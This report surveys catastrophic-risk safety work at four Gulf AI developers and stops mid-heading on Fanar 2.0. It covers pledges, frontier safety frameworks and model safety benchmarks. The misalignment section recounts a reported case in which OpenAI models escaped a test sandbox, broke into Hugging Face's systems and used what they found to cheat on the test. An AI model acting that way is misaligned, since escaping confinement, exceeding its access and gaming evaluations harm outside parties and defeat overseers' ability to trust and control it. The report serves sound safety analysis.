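# Catastrophic-risk safety research at TII, MBZUAI, Humain and QCRI

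## The four institutions and what counts as catastrophic-risk work

Four state-backed institutions in the Gulf build large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots: the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, Humain in Riyadh, and the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) in Doha. In this field, catastrophic risk means the risk that an AI system causes or enables very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties or the loss of human control over AI. Some developers and governments elsewhere test for that risk, write rules about it and fund research on it. Public information only partly shows whether the four Gulf institutions do the same.

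### Owners, roles and sizes

TII is the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC) and makes the Falcon family of models. Its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, describes its strategy in Computer Weekly's *UAE’s TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models* as releasing models openly and keeping them small. The newest releases fit that strategy. Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages* describes a language model for the Emirati dialect with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size), a speech recogniser with 1.6 billion, and a lightweight reader of Arabic documents. Hakim Hacid, chief researcher at TII's AI centre, argues in WAM's *UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (2026) that Falcon shows advanced AI does not need vast computing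 resources. A search of public sources found no staff figure for TII.

MBZUAI is a university that Abu Dhabi founded by law in 2019. It had 116 faculty members and 653 students in February 2026, according to WAM's *MBZUAI marks fifth anniversary with AI milestones* (2026). Its Institute of Foundation Models makes the K2 models and, with partners, the Arabic model Jais. The institute has laboratories in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris.

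Humain is Saudi Arabia's national AI company. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched it in May 2025. PIF now owns 51% of Humain and the oil company Saudi Aramco owns 49%, as Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* reports. The two owners announced the closing of the deal on 1 November 2026. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI and computing assets, and expects to use Humain's infrastructure in its own industrial operations. PIF had earlier moved SCAI, an older AI company it wholly owned, into Humain.

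Humain makes the Arabic model ALLaM, but its largest published target is 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030. The OECD's *HumAIn* (2026) puts PIF's allocation to AI ventures, including Humain, at more than $40 billion. That figure covers chips, power and buildings as well as models, so it is a poor guide to how many people work on ALLaM. No public staff count turned up for Humain either.

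QCRI is part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University, a member of the Qatar Foundation. QCRI develops Fanar, an Arabic model that Qatar's communications ministry sponsors. The closest available measure of the team's size is the author list of the 2026 paper on Fanar 2.0, which has 36 names according to QCRI's *Fanar GenAI Platform*.

The four institutions are very different, which makes it hard to hold them to one standard. A Doha research group of a few dozen people would not need the same safety department as a company planning gigawatts of data centres, even if their models were equally capable.

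### Where MBZUAI ends and G42 begins

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, has published a frontier safety framework. Such a framework sets out which capabilities a developer tests for, what level of capability triggers action, and what the developer then does. G42 is therefore the natural regional comparison for the four institutions, although it is hard to separate from MBZUAI.

As chair of Abu Dhabi's council for AI and advanced technology, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan reconstituted MBZUAI's board in February 2025. He also chairs G42. MBZUAI's *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees* (2025) lists nine trustees. Three of them held posts at G42, according to the biographies in Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI board change signals new phase in university's development*. Peng Xiao is G42's group chief executive, Martin Edelman is its general counsel, and Khaldoon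 Al Mubarak, who chairs the trustees, sits on G42's board. Xiao was still a trustee when he attended the university's anniversary ceremony a year later.

The partners also present the models as joint products. MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, together (MBZUAI, 2025). The announcement of its 70-billion-parameter successor again listed G42, along with the chip maker Cerebras (MBZUAI, 2026). G42's research arm, Inception, also built the Hindi model Nanda with MBZUAI.

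TII's connection is looser. Al Mubarak sits on the board of ATRC, TII's parent. Technical Review Middle East's *Core42 and TII partner to boost UAE digital sovereignty* reports a cybersecurity agreement between TII and Core42, a G42 company.

The shared trustees and press release do not prove that G42's safety rules apply to K2 Think. G42's staff may have tested the model under their own framework, or nobody there may have looked at it. Because of these ties, a finding about MBZUAI "on its own" needs a caveat that a finding about Humain or QCRI does not.

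### Misuse, misalignment and two meanings of alignment

Misuse is harm that a person does with the help of an AI system. For example, someone with no laboratory training might ask a model how to grow a dangerous virus and get step-by-step instructions.

Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introductory essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts a case that came to light in July 2026. During an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test, the company's own models got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and, without being asked to, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

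A model can be dangerous without being misaligned, as CSIS points out. The model in the virus example is dangerous even though it does exactly what its user wants. A less capable model can also be misaligned, for example when it breaks a rule while trying to be helpful. The Hugging Face case involved both problems, because the models had the skill to break in and a goal that no operator had given them.

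The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies, so an institution can work hard on one without addressing the other. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not stop a model from cheating on its tests, and a model trained not to cheat may still help a user poison someone.

"Alignment" needs similar care, because in the Gulf the word often has a second meaning. Alignment research is technical work on detecting, preventing or correcting misalignment. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes one example, the "honeypot", in which researchers put a model in a situation where it could do harm without detection and watch whether it does. Cultural alignment means making a model's answers fit a society's norms, religion and law. An example is QCRI's FanarGuard, a moderation filter for Arabic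 language models that takes culture into account.

Whether a Gulf paper with "alignment" in its title counts as catastrophic-risk work depends on what the researchers measured. FanarGuard, for example, addresses cultural alignment, which is a reasonable goal for an Arabic-language developer because a model that insults its users' religion is a bad product. But FanarGuard could work flawlessly on a model that deceived its developers whenever it had the chance.

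### Testing what a model can do, and testing whether it refuses

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model, with its refusals set aside, can do something severely harmful or help someone do it. The evaluator chooses a particular harm and a particular kind of person who might attempt it, then identifies the point where that person would normally get stuck. The test measures how much further the person gets with the model than with the tools they already have, because a model that only repeats what any search engine would find adds little danger.

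*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough public example in biology. It addresses the worry that language models might let a beginner learn to build a virus from its published genetic sequence. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to work on five tasks that together model the process. They used a common laboratory virus carrying a fluorescent marker as a stand-in. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which reagents to use.

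Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group, of 76 people, could use the internet with all AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that screen out dangerous exchanges) switched off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%) finished it, a difference well within chance. Taken alone, this result suggests that mid-2025 models were not much use to someone trying to build a virus.

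Other results suggest that the models may have helped. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the tasks, people with models tended to get further before they stalled. The researchers pooled the data in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean the models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

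The trial was also too small, given how few participants finished the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish it. They calculate that at the actual, lower rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They caution against reading the result as a worst-case estimate, and the models are now more than a year old. The trial measured the right thing, but 5.2% against 6.6% is weak evidence of safety even for those models and no evidence about later ones.

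Hardly any developer could repeat this wet-laboratory study for every release, and it would be unreasonable to fault QCRI for not running a virology laboratory. Cheaper tests include expert-written question sets, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which a developer can put to a model directly, and studies in which novices write a laboratory plan without carrying it out. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The wet-laboratory result is a reason to interpret that large effect cautiously, since writing a good plan is easier than producing a virus, but the cheaper tests still measure capability.

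A refusal benchmark, by contrast, measures how often a model declines a set of harmful requests. Running one on the models in the trial, with their filters on, would have produced a refusal rate but no information about whether a beginner could keep cells alive. A model may know a great deal about viruses even if it always refuses, and the instructions it gives when it complies may not work. The models in the trial, for example, frequently produced wrong genetic sequences for the cloning task.

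*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a model can do when testers push it to its limit, from propensities, which are what it tends to do by default. Under this distinction, a refusal benchmark is a narrow test of propensity. It is useful, especially for a model available only through the developer's own service, where ordinary users mostly encounter the default behaviour.

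Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests is much less informative when the model has open weights, meaning that its developer has published its parameters for anyone to download. The developer cannot recall them, and anyone who has them can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Barnett and Thiergart also argue that a misuse test is reassuring only if the testers are better than attackers at drawing out what a model can do, and that publishing the weights makes attackers essentially as able to do this as the testers. TII and MBZUAI release Falcon and K2, respectively, with open weights, so it is more informative to test what these models could do after someone has removed their refusals.

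### Three questions, and what silence is worth

The evidence must show whether each institution tests its models for dangerous capabilities, publishes a frontier safety framework, and funds or carries out technical alignment research. Dangerous-capability testing requires a reported test of what a model can do in a field such as biology or cyberattack, so a refusal rate does not count. A frontier safety framework should contain at least one capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. A general statement of AI ethics does not qualify because it sets no such threshold, nor does signing the Seoul commitments, the voluntary pledges that AI organisations made in May 2024, because a signature is only a promise.

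It is fairly easy to establish that an institution does catastrophic-risk work, because one document is enough, but much harder to establish that it does none. Capability tests have the same asymmetry, since they can show that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 5% of the time on a published test of exploiting one class of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it succeeded 71% of the time on a single attempt and 100% with several.

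Searching for documents has the same weakness. An institution may run tests and keep the results private, sometimes for good reason. A detailed report on how a model helps with pathogens could itself be dangerous. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board that included biosecurity and national-security experts weigh the risks of publishing their trial before it appeared. A state-owned developer may also report only to a ministry. An English search may also miss documents published in Arabic.

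Still, finding no published tests is some evidence that an institution doesn't run them, and its strength depends on how likely the institution would be to publish them. Let *p* be the probability a reader initially assigns to an institution testing for dangerous capabilities, and *q* the probability that it would publish the fact if it did. If a thorough search finds nothing, the probability that it tests falls to *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*). To illustrate with invented numbers, if *p* is 50%, finding nothing lowers it to about 17% for an institution that would publish four times in five, but only to about 44% for one that would publish one time in five.

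MBZUAI probably belongs near the first case. It describes K2 Think as open from training data to deployment code, and a developer that publishes its training data would seem to have little reason to hide the existence of a safety test, even if it withheld the details. QCRI writes research papers about its models, and TII has made openness a policy, so if they report no safety tests, that should also be some evidence that they ran none. Humain is nearer the second case. It is a company whose public record consists largely of deals and data-centre plans, so the lack of a reported test is only weak evidence that it ran none.

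Selective publication can also make an institution's safety work look stronger than it is, because institutions announce what flatters them. Grey and Segerie warn of "safetywashing", the practice of presenting improvements in capability as advances in safety. Aaraj promises in Computer Weekly that TII will keep investing in "ethically governed innovation". She may well mean it, but the phrase does not specify a test, a threshold or a research budget, so all three questions remain open.

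## Pledges and written safety policies

TII is the only one of the four institutions listed as having joined the Seoul commitments. It joined in May 2024 alongside G42, which is also based in Abu Dhabi, and both promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit. G42 published its framework days before the deadline. TII had not published one as of December 2025, the date of the latest public list that names it.

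### What TII promised

Sixteen organisations initially made the pledge. Jackson (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, lists them by country: nine from the United States, two each from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each from Canada, France and China. TII was the only government research institute among them. The UK government published the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, on 21 May 2024 and added further names on 7 February 2025.

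Each signatory promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France, according to the archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government described the obligation the same way when the Seoul summit closed. The French summit took place in Paris in February 2025, so TII had about nine months to publish its framework.

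The rest of the text is a procedure in eight numbered paragraphs. A signatory first assesses the risks of a model before releasing it and, as appropriate, before and during training. The assessment should cover what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also use results from outside testers, including the signatory's own government, as appropriate.

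The signatory then sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It has to explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A threshold may be based on a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or the setting in which people use it, but it should be possible to check whether a model has crossed the threshold. The signatory also monitors how close its models are to the thresholds.

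The signatory then sets out its safeguards and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. It may continue developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This last clause matters more for TII than for most signatories because TII publishes its weights. Suppose TII had set its threshold at a model that lets a beginner produce a dangerous virus, and a new Falcon model crossed it. A company that runs a model on its own servers could add a filter, watch for abuse and withdraw the model if the filter failed. TII could do none of this once people had downloaded Falcon, so it would have to withhold the model much sooner than such a company would.

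The remaining paragraphs concern accountability. Signatories pledge to assign roles and resources to the work, report publicly on how they are carrying it out, and explain what part outsiders play. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should still share it with trusted parties such as their home government. TII, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, could easily do this and may have shared some of its safety work that way. But the exception covers sensitive details, and it seems unlikely to cover a whole framework, since publishing one was the point of the pledge.

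The signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices. These include internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and public reporting of what a model can and cannot do.

None of this is binding. A signatory that ignores the pledge risks bad publicity at most, and only if someone tracks whether it complies. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, told Jackson that he had seen no mention of consequences for companies that fell short. Jackson also quotes Fran Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who objected that companies would decide for themselves what was dangerous.

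### What followed the signature

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, keeps the main record of frontier AI safety policies, a type of policy it proposed in 2023. The December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve developers with a published policy, not including TII: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

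METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a page that tracks the pledge, explicitly listed TII in December 2025 among six signatories that had not yet published a framework. The other five were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. An earlier version of the page also included Nvidia, which has since published its framework.

METR lists two more signatories, IBM and Samsung, separately. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. If neither counts as having delivered, ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025 and six had not. TII was among the six, as was Mistral, the best-known French developer. One of the two signatories from the Emirates had published a framework, but two is too small a sample to show anything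 about the region.

The evidence about TII is good up to December 2025, because METR was checking named signatories against a specific promise. TII missed its deadline by at least ten months. The evidence for 2026 is poor. In November 2026 METR was still offering the December 2025 edition of its comparison, which would not include any framework TII had published since. METR might also have missed a document that TII posted without announcing it, although TII would have had good reason to tell METR, which was listing it as a defaulter.

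The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, also graded the signatories on 19 February 2025, nine days after the date it treated as the deadline. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, and six organisations received an F. Ten of the sixteen signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge.

The announcement does not give a grade for TII. TII likely received an F, since it had published nothing that METR counted as a framework, and the number of F grades equals the number of original signatories that METR lists without one. But the match could be a coincidence, and the announcement is unclear about whether every signatory received a grade. TII is almost certainly among the ten that fell short, because publishing a framework was the central component.

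Among the developers that did publish, the Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. METR's comparison partly supports this criticism. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, and Naver's, Cohere's and Nvidia's had none. Some of the existing thresholds are also weak tests of capability. For biology and chemistry, xAI's criterion for releasing a system was that it answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, which measures how often the system refuses rather than what it can do. TII could have met its deadline with a fairly thin document, as others did.

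### Whether small models fall outside the pledge

TII could argue that it never owed a framework. The commitments define frontier AI as versatile, highly capable models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". In AGORA's copy, the definition also limits every reference to models or systems in the commitments to frontier ones. TII has chosen to build small models, and if none of them matches the most advanced models, the duties may never have applied to it. This argument is based on the wording of the commitments, not on a statement by TII.

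Much of the text supports this reading. The duty to assess risk applies to the signatories' "frontier models or systems", and the thresholds and the promise to withhold a model follow from that assessment. Even the promise to publish is linked to frontier models, because the framework is supposed to demonstrate how a signatory has developed and deployed them responsibly, and an organisation without any would have nothing to demonstrate. This reading would also be sensible in many cases. TII's recent releases include a speech recogniser and a model that reads Arabic documents, and testing whether either could help with biological weapons would waste money.

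On the strict reading, the pledge covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so at any moment it binds only a handful of companies. Samsung, Naver, Cohere and IBM would have signed a document that placed no obligations on them. Yet Naver, Cohere and G42 all published frameworks, though few people would count them among the makers of the world's most advanced models. This is reasonable evidence that some signatories read the pledge more broadly, although a company may also publish a framework for publicity.

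The definition also lacks a date. On one reading, "the most advanced models" are whichever models lead on the day of a release. A developer that stayed two years behind the leaders would then always be exempt, even as its models became more dangerous. This fits badly with the purpose of the pledge, because the harm a person can do with a model's advice on viruses depends on how good the advice is, not on whether a better model exists elsewhere. On the other reading, the standard is the best models of May 2024, when the signatories made the pledge. That standard is fixed, so a small model released much later could exceed it. TII's defence would then depend on measurements of Falcon's capability and could weaken with each new release.

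The timing of risk assessments also makes the exemption difficult to claim. Signatories are supposed to assess risk before and during training as well as before release, where appropriate, but a developer cannot be sure before training ends how capable the finished model will be. To claim the exemption honestly, it would need a way to tell whether a model was approaching the frontier, and writing that method down would already produce a good part of a framework.

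The commitments also let signatories change how they meet them as the science develops, but signatories promised to be open about such changes and explain them in public updates. Concluding that the duties did not apply to it would be a much bigger change for a signatory than revising a test, so it would be odd if only the revision required a public explanation.

TII could have done this with little effort by adapting a template that METR has drafted for developers whose models are below the frontier. The developer writes down the conditions under which it considers its models too weak to need intensive testing. Once any of those conditions fails, it tests more intensively for hazardous capabilities and adopts safeguards to match. METR offers its templates as illustrations and does not recommend them as they stand, but an adapted version could be just a few pages long. TII would have to state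 which facts about Falcon make it safe to skip the intensive tests, and outsiders could then check those facts.

The definition therefore gives TII a fair argument for not running a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations on a 7-billion-parameter dialect model, but a much weaker one for publishing nothing. TII signed a pledge with a deadline, received any credit that came with signing, and could have met the deadline by explaining why its models were out of scope.

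### G42's framework as the comparison

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the deadline. In its announcement, G42 (2025) credits METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, with helping to shape the framework. METR's later description of it is therefore not fully independent. METR also says that listing a document does not mean endorsing it.

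By METR's count, G42's framework is one of only six that have all nine elements METR looks for. The others are from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The elements include capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, and tests that draw out a model's full capabilities. The count measures coverage, though, and a developer can cover an element in one vague sentence.

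The thresholds are a good place to look for vagueness, because everything else in a framework depends on them. G42 has two. A model crosses the cyber threshold if it can automate powerful attacks "in a way that could cause critical damage". The biological threshold has two parts, one about helping a beginner and one about designing new weapons that could do substantially more damage than existing ones. The part about beginners can be set beside the equivalent passages that METR quotes from other developers' frameworks, in the versions current in December 2025:

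| Developer | Who receives the help | What the help is measured against | What it enables |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | A person with only introductory biology experience | None given | Developing a biological weapon |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | None given | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon |
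| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | The tools available in 2021 | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research and tools | Reliably producing and deploying such a weapon |

G42's wording is about as specific as Anthropic's on who receives the help, but neither passage includes a baseline for what that person could do without the model. A tester who saw a beginner succeed with a G42 model would want to know whether the same person would have succeeded without it, which is why Hong and colleagues included an internet-only group in their laboratory trial. OpenAI's and Amazon's wording requires the tester to find out. Because the passage from G42's framework does not, two honest testers could look at the same result and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

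Accounts of the framework differ on whether it covers autonomous operation. G42's press release describes thresholds for biological threats, cybersecurity and "autonomous decision-making risks", and Cabral (2025), in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*, also mentions autonomous operations. But the passage that METR quotes from the framework contains only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, in what G42 calls an initial list. G42's web summary confirms that the press release overstated the framework's coverage, since it places autonomous operation, along with advanced manipulation, under "potential future additions".

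The skill that OpenAI's models used to break into Hugging Face might have met G42's cyber threshold, but neither of G42's thresholds covers misalignment, such as a model using that skill on its own initiative.

When a model reaches a threshold, G42 applies safeguards on two scales of four levels each. On the deployment scale, the first level has basic safeguards, the second adds real-time monitoring and filters on user prompts, and the third adds red-teaming and a phased release. The summary describes the fourth only as maximum safety protocols for high-stakes models, so the measures are least clear for the models that pose the greatest risk.

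The other scale covers protection against the theft of model weights, from basic precautions to what G42 calls maximum security measures. Its first level is for models with no significant security risks, and it is the only level for which the summary mentions possible open-source release. If TII adopted the same rule, it would have to establish that each Falcon model belonged at the lowest level before releasing it openly. TII may already do this privately, but a written rule would require it to have a reason for each release.

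A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the framework. The press release names four members, all of whom work at G42: Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, who leads the board; Martin Edelman, the general counsel; Alexander Trafton, who is in charge of technology risk; and Adele O'Herlihy, who runs the responsible AI team. Jackson is also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company that builds models such as Nanda, so he has to judge whether his own company's models are safe to release. Insiders know the models best and can act quickly, but any independent check has to come from outside the board.

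G42 promised to carry out internal audits, undergo an external review every year and publish a transparency report, which its web summary describes as annual. It also launched a public leaderboard of models' risks in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. G42 planned to set up governance structures and basic security in a first phase of six months, scale up safeguards, red-teaming and monitoring in a second phase of six months, and continue making improvements after that. Counting from publication, the second phase should have ended in February 2026, and the first annual review and transparency report were due by about then. A transparency report with test results would be better evidence of G42's conduct than the framework, which records only intentions. The framework was still available on G42's site in May 2026.

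### Humain, MBZUAI and QCRI

The other three institutions do not appear to have joined the Seoul commitments. METR names all twenty signatories, which are the original sixteen and four companies that joined later (Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax). None of the three institutions is among them, or among the developers that METR lists as having published a framework.

The absence of MBZUAI, Humain and QCRI from METR's lists means less than TII's. METR had a reason to look for a framework from TII, because TII had promised one. The other three had made no such promise, and METR could easily have overlooked a policy written in Arabic or included only in a technical report. The lists show at most that, up to December 2025, none of the three had published a framework prominent enough for a specialist organisation to notice.

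Humain's failure to sign is the simplest to explain, because PIF launched it in May 2025, a year after the Seoul summit and three months after the one in Paris. The UK government last recorded new signatories in February 2025, so the list may have been inactive for as long as Humain has existed. METR compiled its lists before the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, so they cannot show whether Humain or anyone else in the Gulf made a pledge there.

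A Humain policy on data protection, or on keeping a chatbot's answers within Saudi cultural and political norms, would not replace a safety framework, because neither would require tests for dangerous capabilities or specify a response if a test found one.

If Humain signed the Seoul commitments, they would cover only part of its business. Signatories make promises about the models they develop and deploy themselves. The commitments would therefore apply to ALLaM but not to Humain's data centres, because the text has no rule for companies that rent computing power to other developers. For much of Humain's planned business, the relevant policy would be one about its customers.

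Nearly all the signatories of such pledges are companies, but TII is a research institute and signed too, so "these pledges are meant for companies" would be a weak reason for MBZUAI and QCRI to hold back. A better reason for a university is that a full framework requires people to run evaluations and a body with the power to stop a release, and a group of a few dozen researchers may have neither. METR's template for developers below the frontier would suit such a group, because most of the work begins only when a model becomes capable enough to need it.

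MBZUAI also has a link to G42's framework through Edelman, an MBZUAI trustee who sits on G42's governance board. G42 could apply the framework to the models it launches with the university, or the university could adopt the same rules for its own releases. A sentence in the release documents for K2 Think would be enough to show that either had happened.

The governments of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, according to Jackson, along with 25 other countries and the European Union. Qatar is not on the list. The signatories agreed to work together on risk thresholds for frontier AI that could help someone obtain biological or chemical weapons, or that could evade human oversight without permission. On paper, the Saudi and Emirati governments have therefore accepted that loss of control needs a risk threshold, which goes further than G42's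 framework. The statement places no duty on Humain, TII or MBZUAI, but all three are state-backed, so either government could ask its own developers for a framework without passing a law.

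## What the developers report testing when they release a model

A developer can test for dangerous capabilities without first writing a framework, and would normally publish the results in the new model's technical report. The reports on MBZUAI's K2 Think, QCRI's Fanar 2.0 and Jais 2, which MBZUAI built with partners, all have safety chapters. These contain dozens of scores, most of which measure how a model responds to harmful, offensive or misleading prompts. None measures what a model could do in biology, chemistry, cyberattack or autonomous operation if someone removed its refusals.

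There is less evidence on the other two institutions, TII and Humain. TII evaluated the safety of its reasoning model Falcon-H1R, and QCRI and the Jais team have published safety scores for Humain's ALLaM.

### K2 Think

K2 Think has the most detailed results. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe in *K2-Think* how they turned Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, into a system for hard reasoning problems. They first fine-tuned it on worked answers in mathematics, coding, science, instruction-following and general chat. They then used reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems with checkable answers, rewarding the model when it answered correctly.

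Cheng and colleagues list no safety material in either training stage. Many developers add a stage that trains the model on preferences between pairs of answers, which is a common way to teach it to refuse harmful requests. They rewarded correctness instead, which they describe as simpler and cheaper. K2 Think still refuses many harmful requests, and it probably learned to do this from Qwen or from the worked answers.

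For the safety chapter, the team ran K2 Think on 23 public benchmarks, with 100 test cases from each. They report a "safe score" between 0 and 1, apparently the share of cases that the model handled safely, and sort the benchmarks into four groups:

- High-risk content refusal (seven benchmarks, average 0.83) measures whether the model declines direct requests for harmful material.
- Conversational robustness (three benchmarks, 0.89) measures whether it keeps declining over a long exchange.
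- Cybersecurity and data protection (three benchmarks, 0.56) measures whether it leaks information or helps with cyberattacks.
- Jailbreak resistance (ten benchmarks, 0.72) measures whether it holds out against prompts that people have designed to get around its refusals.

The overall score is the average of the four, 0.75, which the team calls a solid baseline. K2 Think scored at least 0.95 on four of the seven refusal benchmarks, but only 0.56 on HarmBench, a set of harmful instructions, and 0.49 on a set about physical harm. Its jailbreak scores ranged from 0.96 to 0.37, high against obvious attacks and low against indirect ones.

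The cybersecurity category has three benchmarks, none of which tests offensive skill. One measures whether the model leaks personal information (K2 Think scored 0.86), and another measures whether it helps with hacking (0.47). The third measures whether it reveals its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer places before each conversation (0.35).

This third score matters most for catastrophic risk. If it is the share of safe responses, K2 Think responded unsafely to 53 of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. With so few requests, the true rate of safe responses could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 57%, and even 57% is poor. The score does not measure whether any attack code in the 53 unsafe responses would work. A test of offensive skill would give the model a computer system with a known flaw and check whether it can break in.

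Cheng and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and write that they are working on them in the public-facing deployment. Fixes made there would not change the published weights. The team considers safe operation "essential" for an open release, but the safety chapter gives no minimum score that the model had to reach before release.

The team published a score of 0.47 for declining to help hackers, so it does not seem to be hiding bad results. It would probably have mentioned a dangerous-capability evaluation if it had run one.

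The effort of testing is unlikely to explain the gap. To measure K2 Think's general ability, the team averaged 16 runs on each benchmark. One benchmark was GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, and K2 Think answered 71% of them correctly. GPQA-Diamond tests scientific knowledge, not help with weapons, but question sets on hazardous biology work in much the same way, so the team could have run one with little extra effort.

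All of these results apply to the original K2 Think, and its larger successor would need tests of its own.

### Jais 2

Jais 2, from MBZUAI, Cerebras and Inception (G42's research arm), has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Unlike the K2 Think team, the Jais team describes extensive safety training on two large sets of examples (*Jais 2*, 2026).

The first set covers offensive language. The team combined 30 public datasets of Arabic text, much of it from social media, and had a language model explain why each sentence was or was not offensive. They then removed examples where the explanation contradicted the original label, which left 136,393.

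The second set has about 116,000 synthetic questions and answers. Many of the questions are challenging or accusatory, and the answers show the model how to respond safely. The team divided them into 30 types of risk. Five are general, such as misinformation and malicious use. The other 25 concern the politics, society and history of the Arab world, including electoral corruption, megaprojects, labour migration and past wars. About 66,000 of the examples belong to these regional types. Advice on building a weapon would presumably come under malicious use or information hazards, which are both general types.

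For the main safety test, the team used an Arabic benchmark of about 5,800 prompts and asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge the answers. Without a special system prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model answered 82.8% of the general prompts safely. GPT-5 judged the answers to the regional prompts twice, and rated 88.7% safe from a governmental perspective and 93.3% safe from an oppositional one.

"Safe" has an unusual meaning in the regional part. For questions about regional disputes, one criterion is whether the answer would "confirm the country's narrative" and affirm its historical claims. Another set of criteria covers whether the answer avoids criticising the customs of any group or religion. An evasive answer about a border dispute could therefore score better than a frank and accurate one. These criteria measure cultural alignment, and including them in the general score would make it harder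 to interpret as a measure of misuse.

The team also changed the test. They first used the benchmark's own criteria with an older judge, GPT-4o, but when they checked a sample by hand, they found that many answers marked unsafe were harmless. They rewrote a criterion that had counted only refusals as safe so that it also accepted balanced answers to political questions. This seems sensible, and their own comparisons remain fair because they applied the change to every model they tested. But readers cannot compare the new scores directly with those the benchmark's creators published.

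The most informative result comes from a system prompt the team wrote to make the model safer. The English version tells the model to refuse instructions for explosives, toxic agents, weapons and cyberattacks, among other things. The Arabic version more broadly bans information that could cause harm or break the law, and requires complete neutrality on political and cultural topics.

With this prompt, the larger Jais 2 model's rate of unsafe answers fell from 11.3% to 0.9% on regional questions judged from the governmental perspective. On the general questions, which include malicious use, it fell only from 17.2% to 12%. The prompt was therefore much better at preventing politically unsafe answers than other harmful ones.

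The prompt also does not protect the open weights, because anyone who runs Jais 2 on their own computers can leave it out. The scores without the prompt are the relevant ones for these users.

### Fanar 2.0

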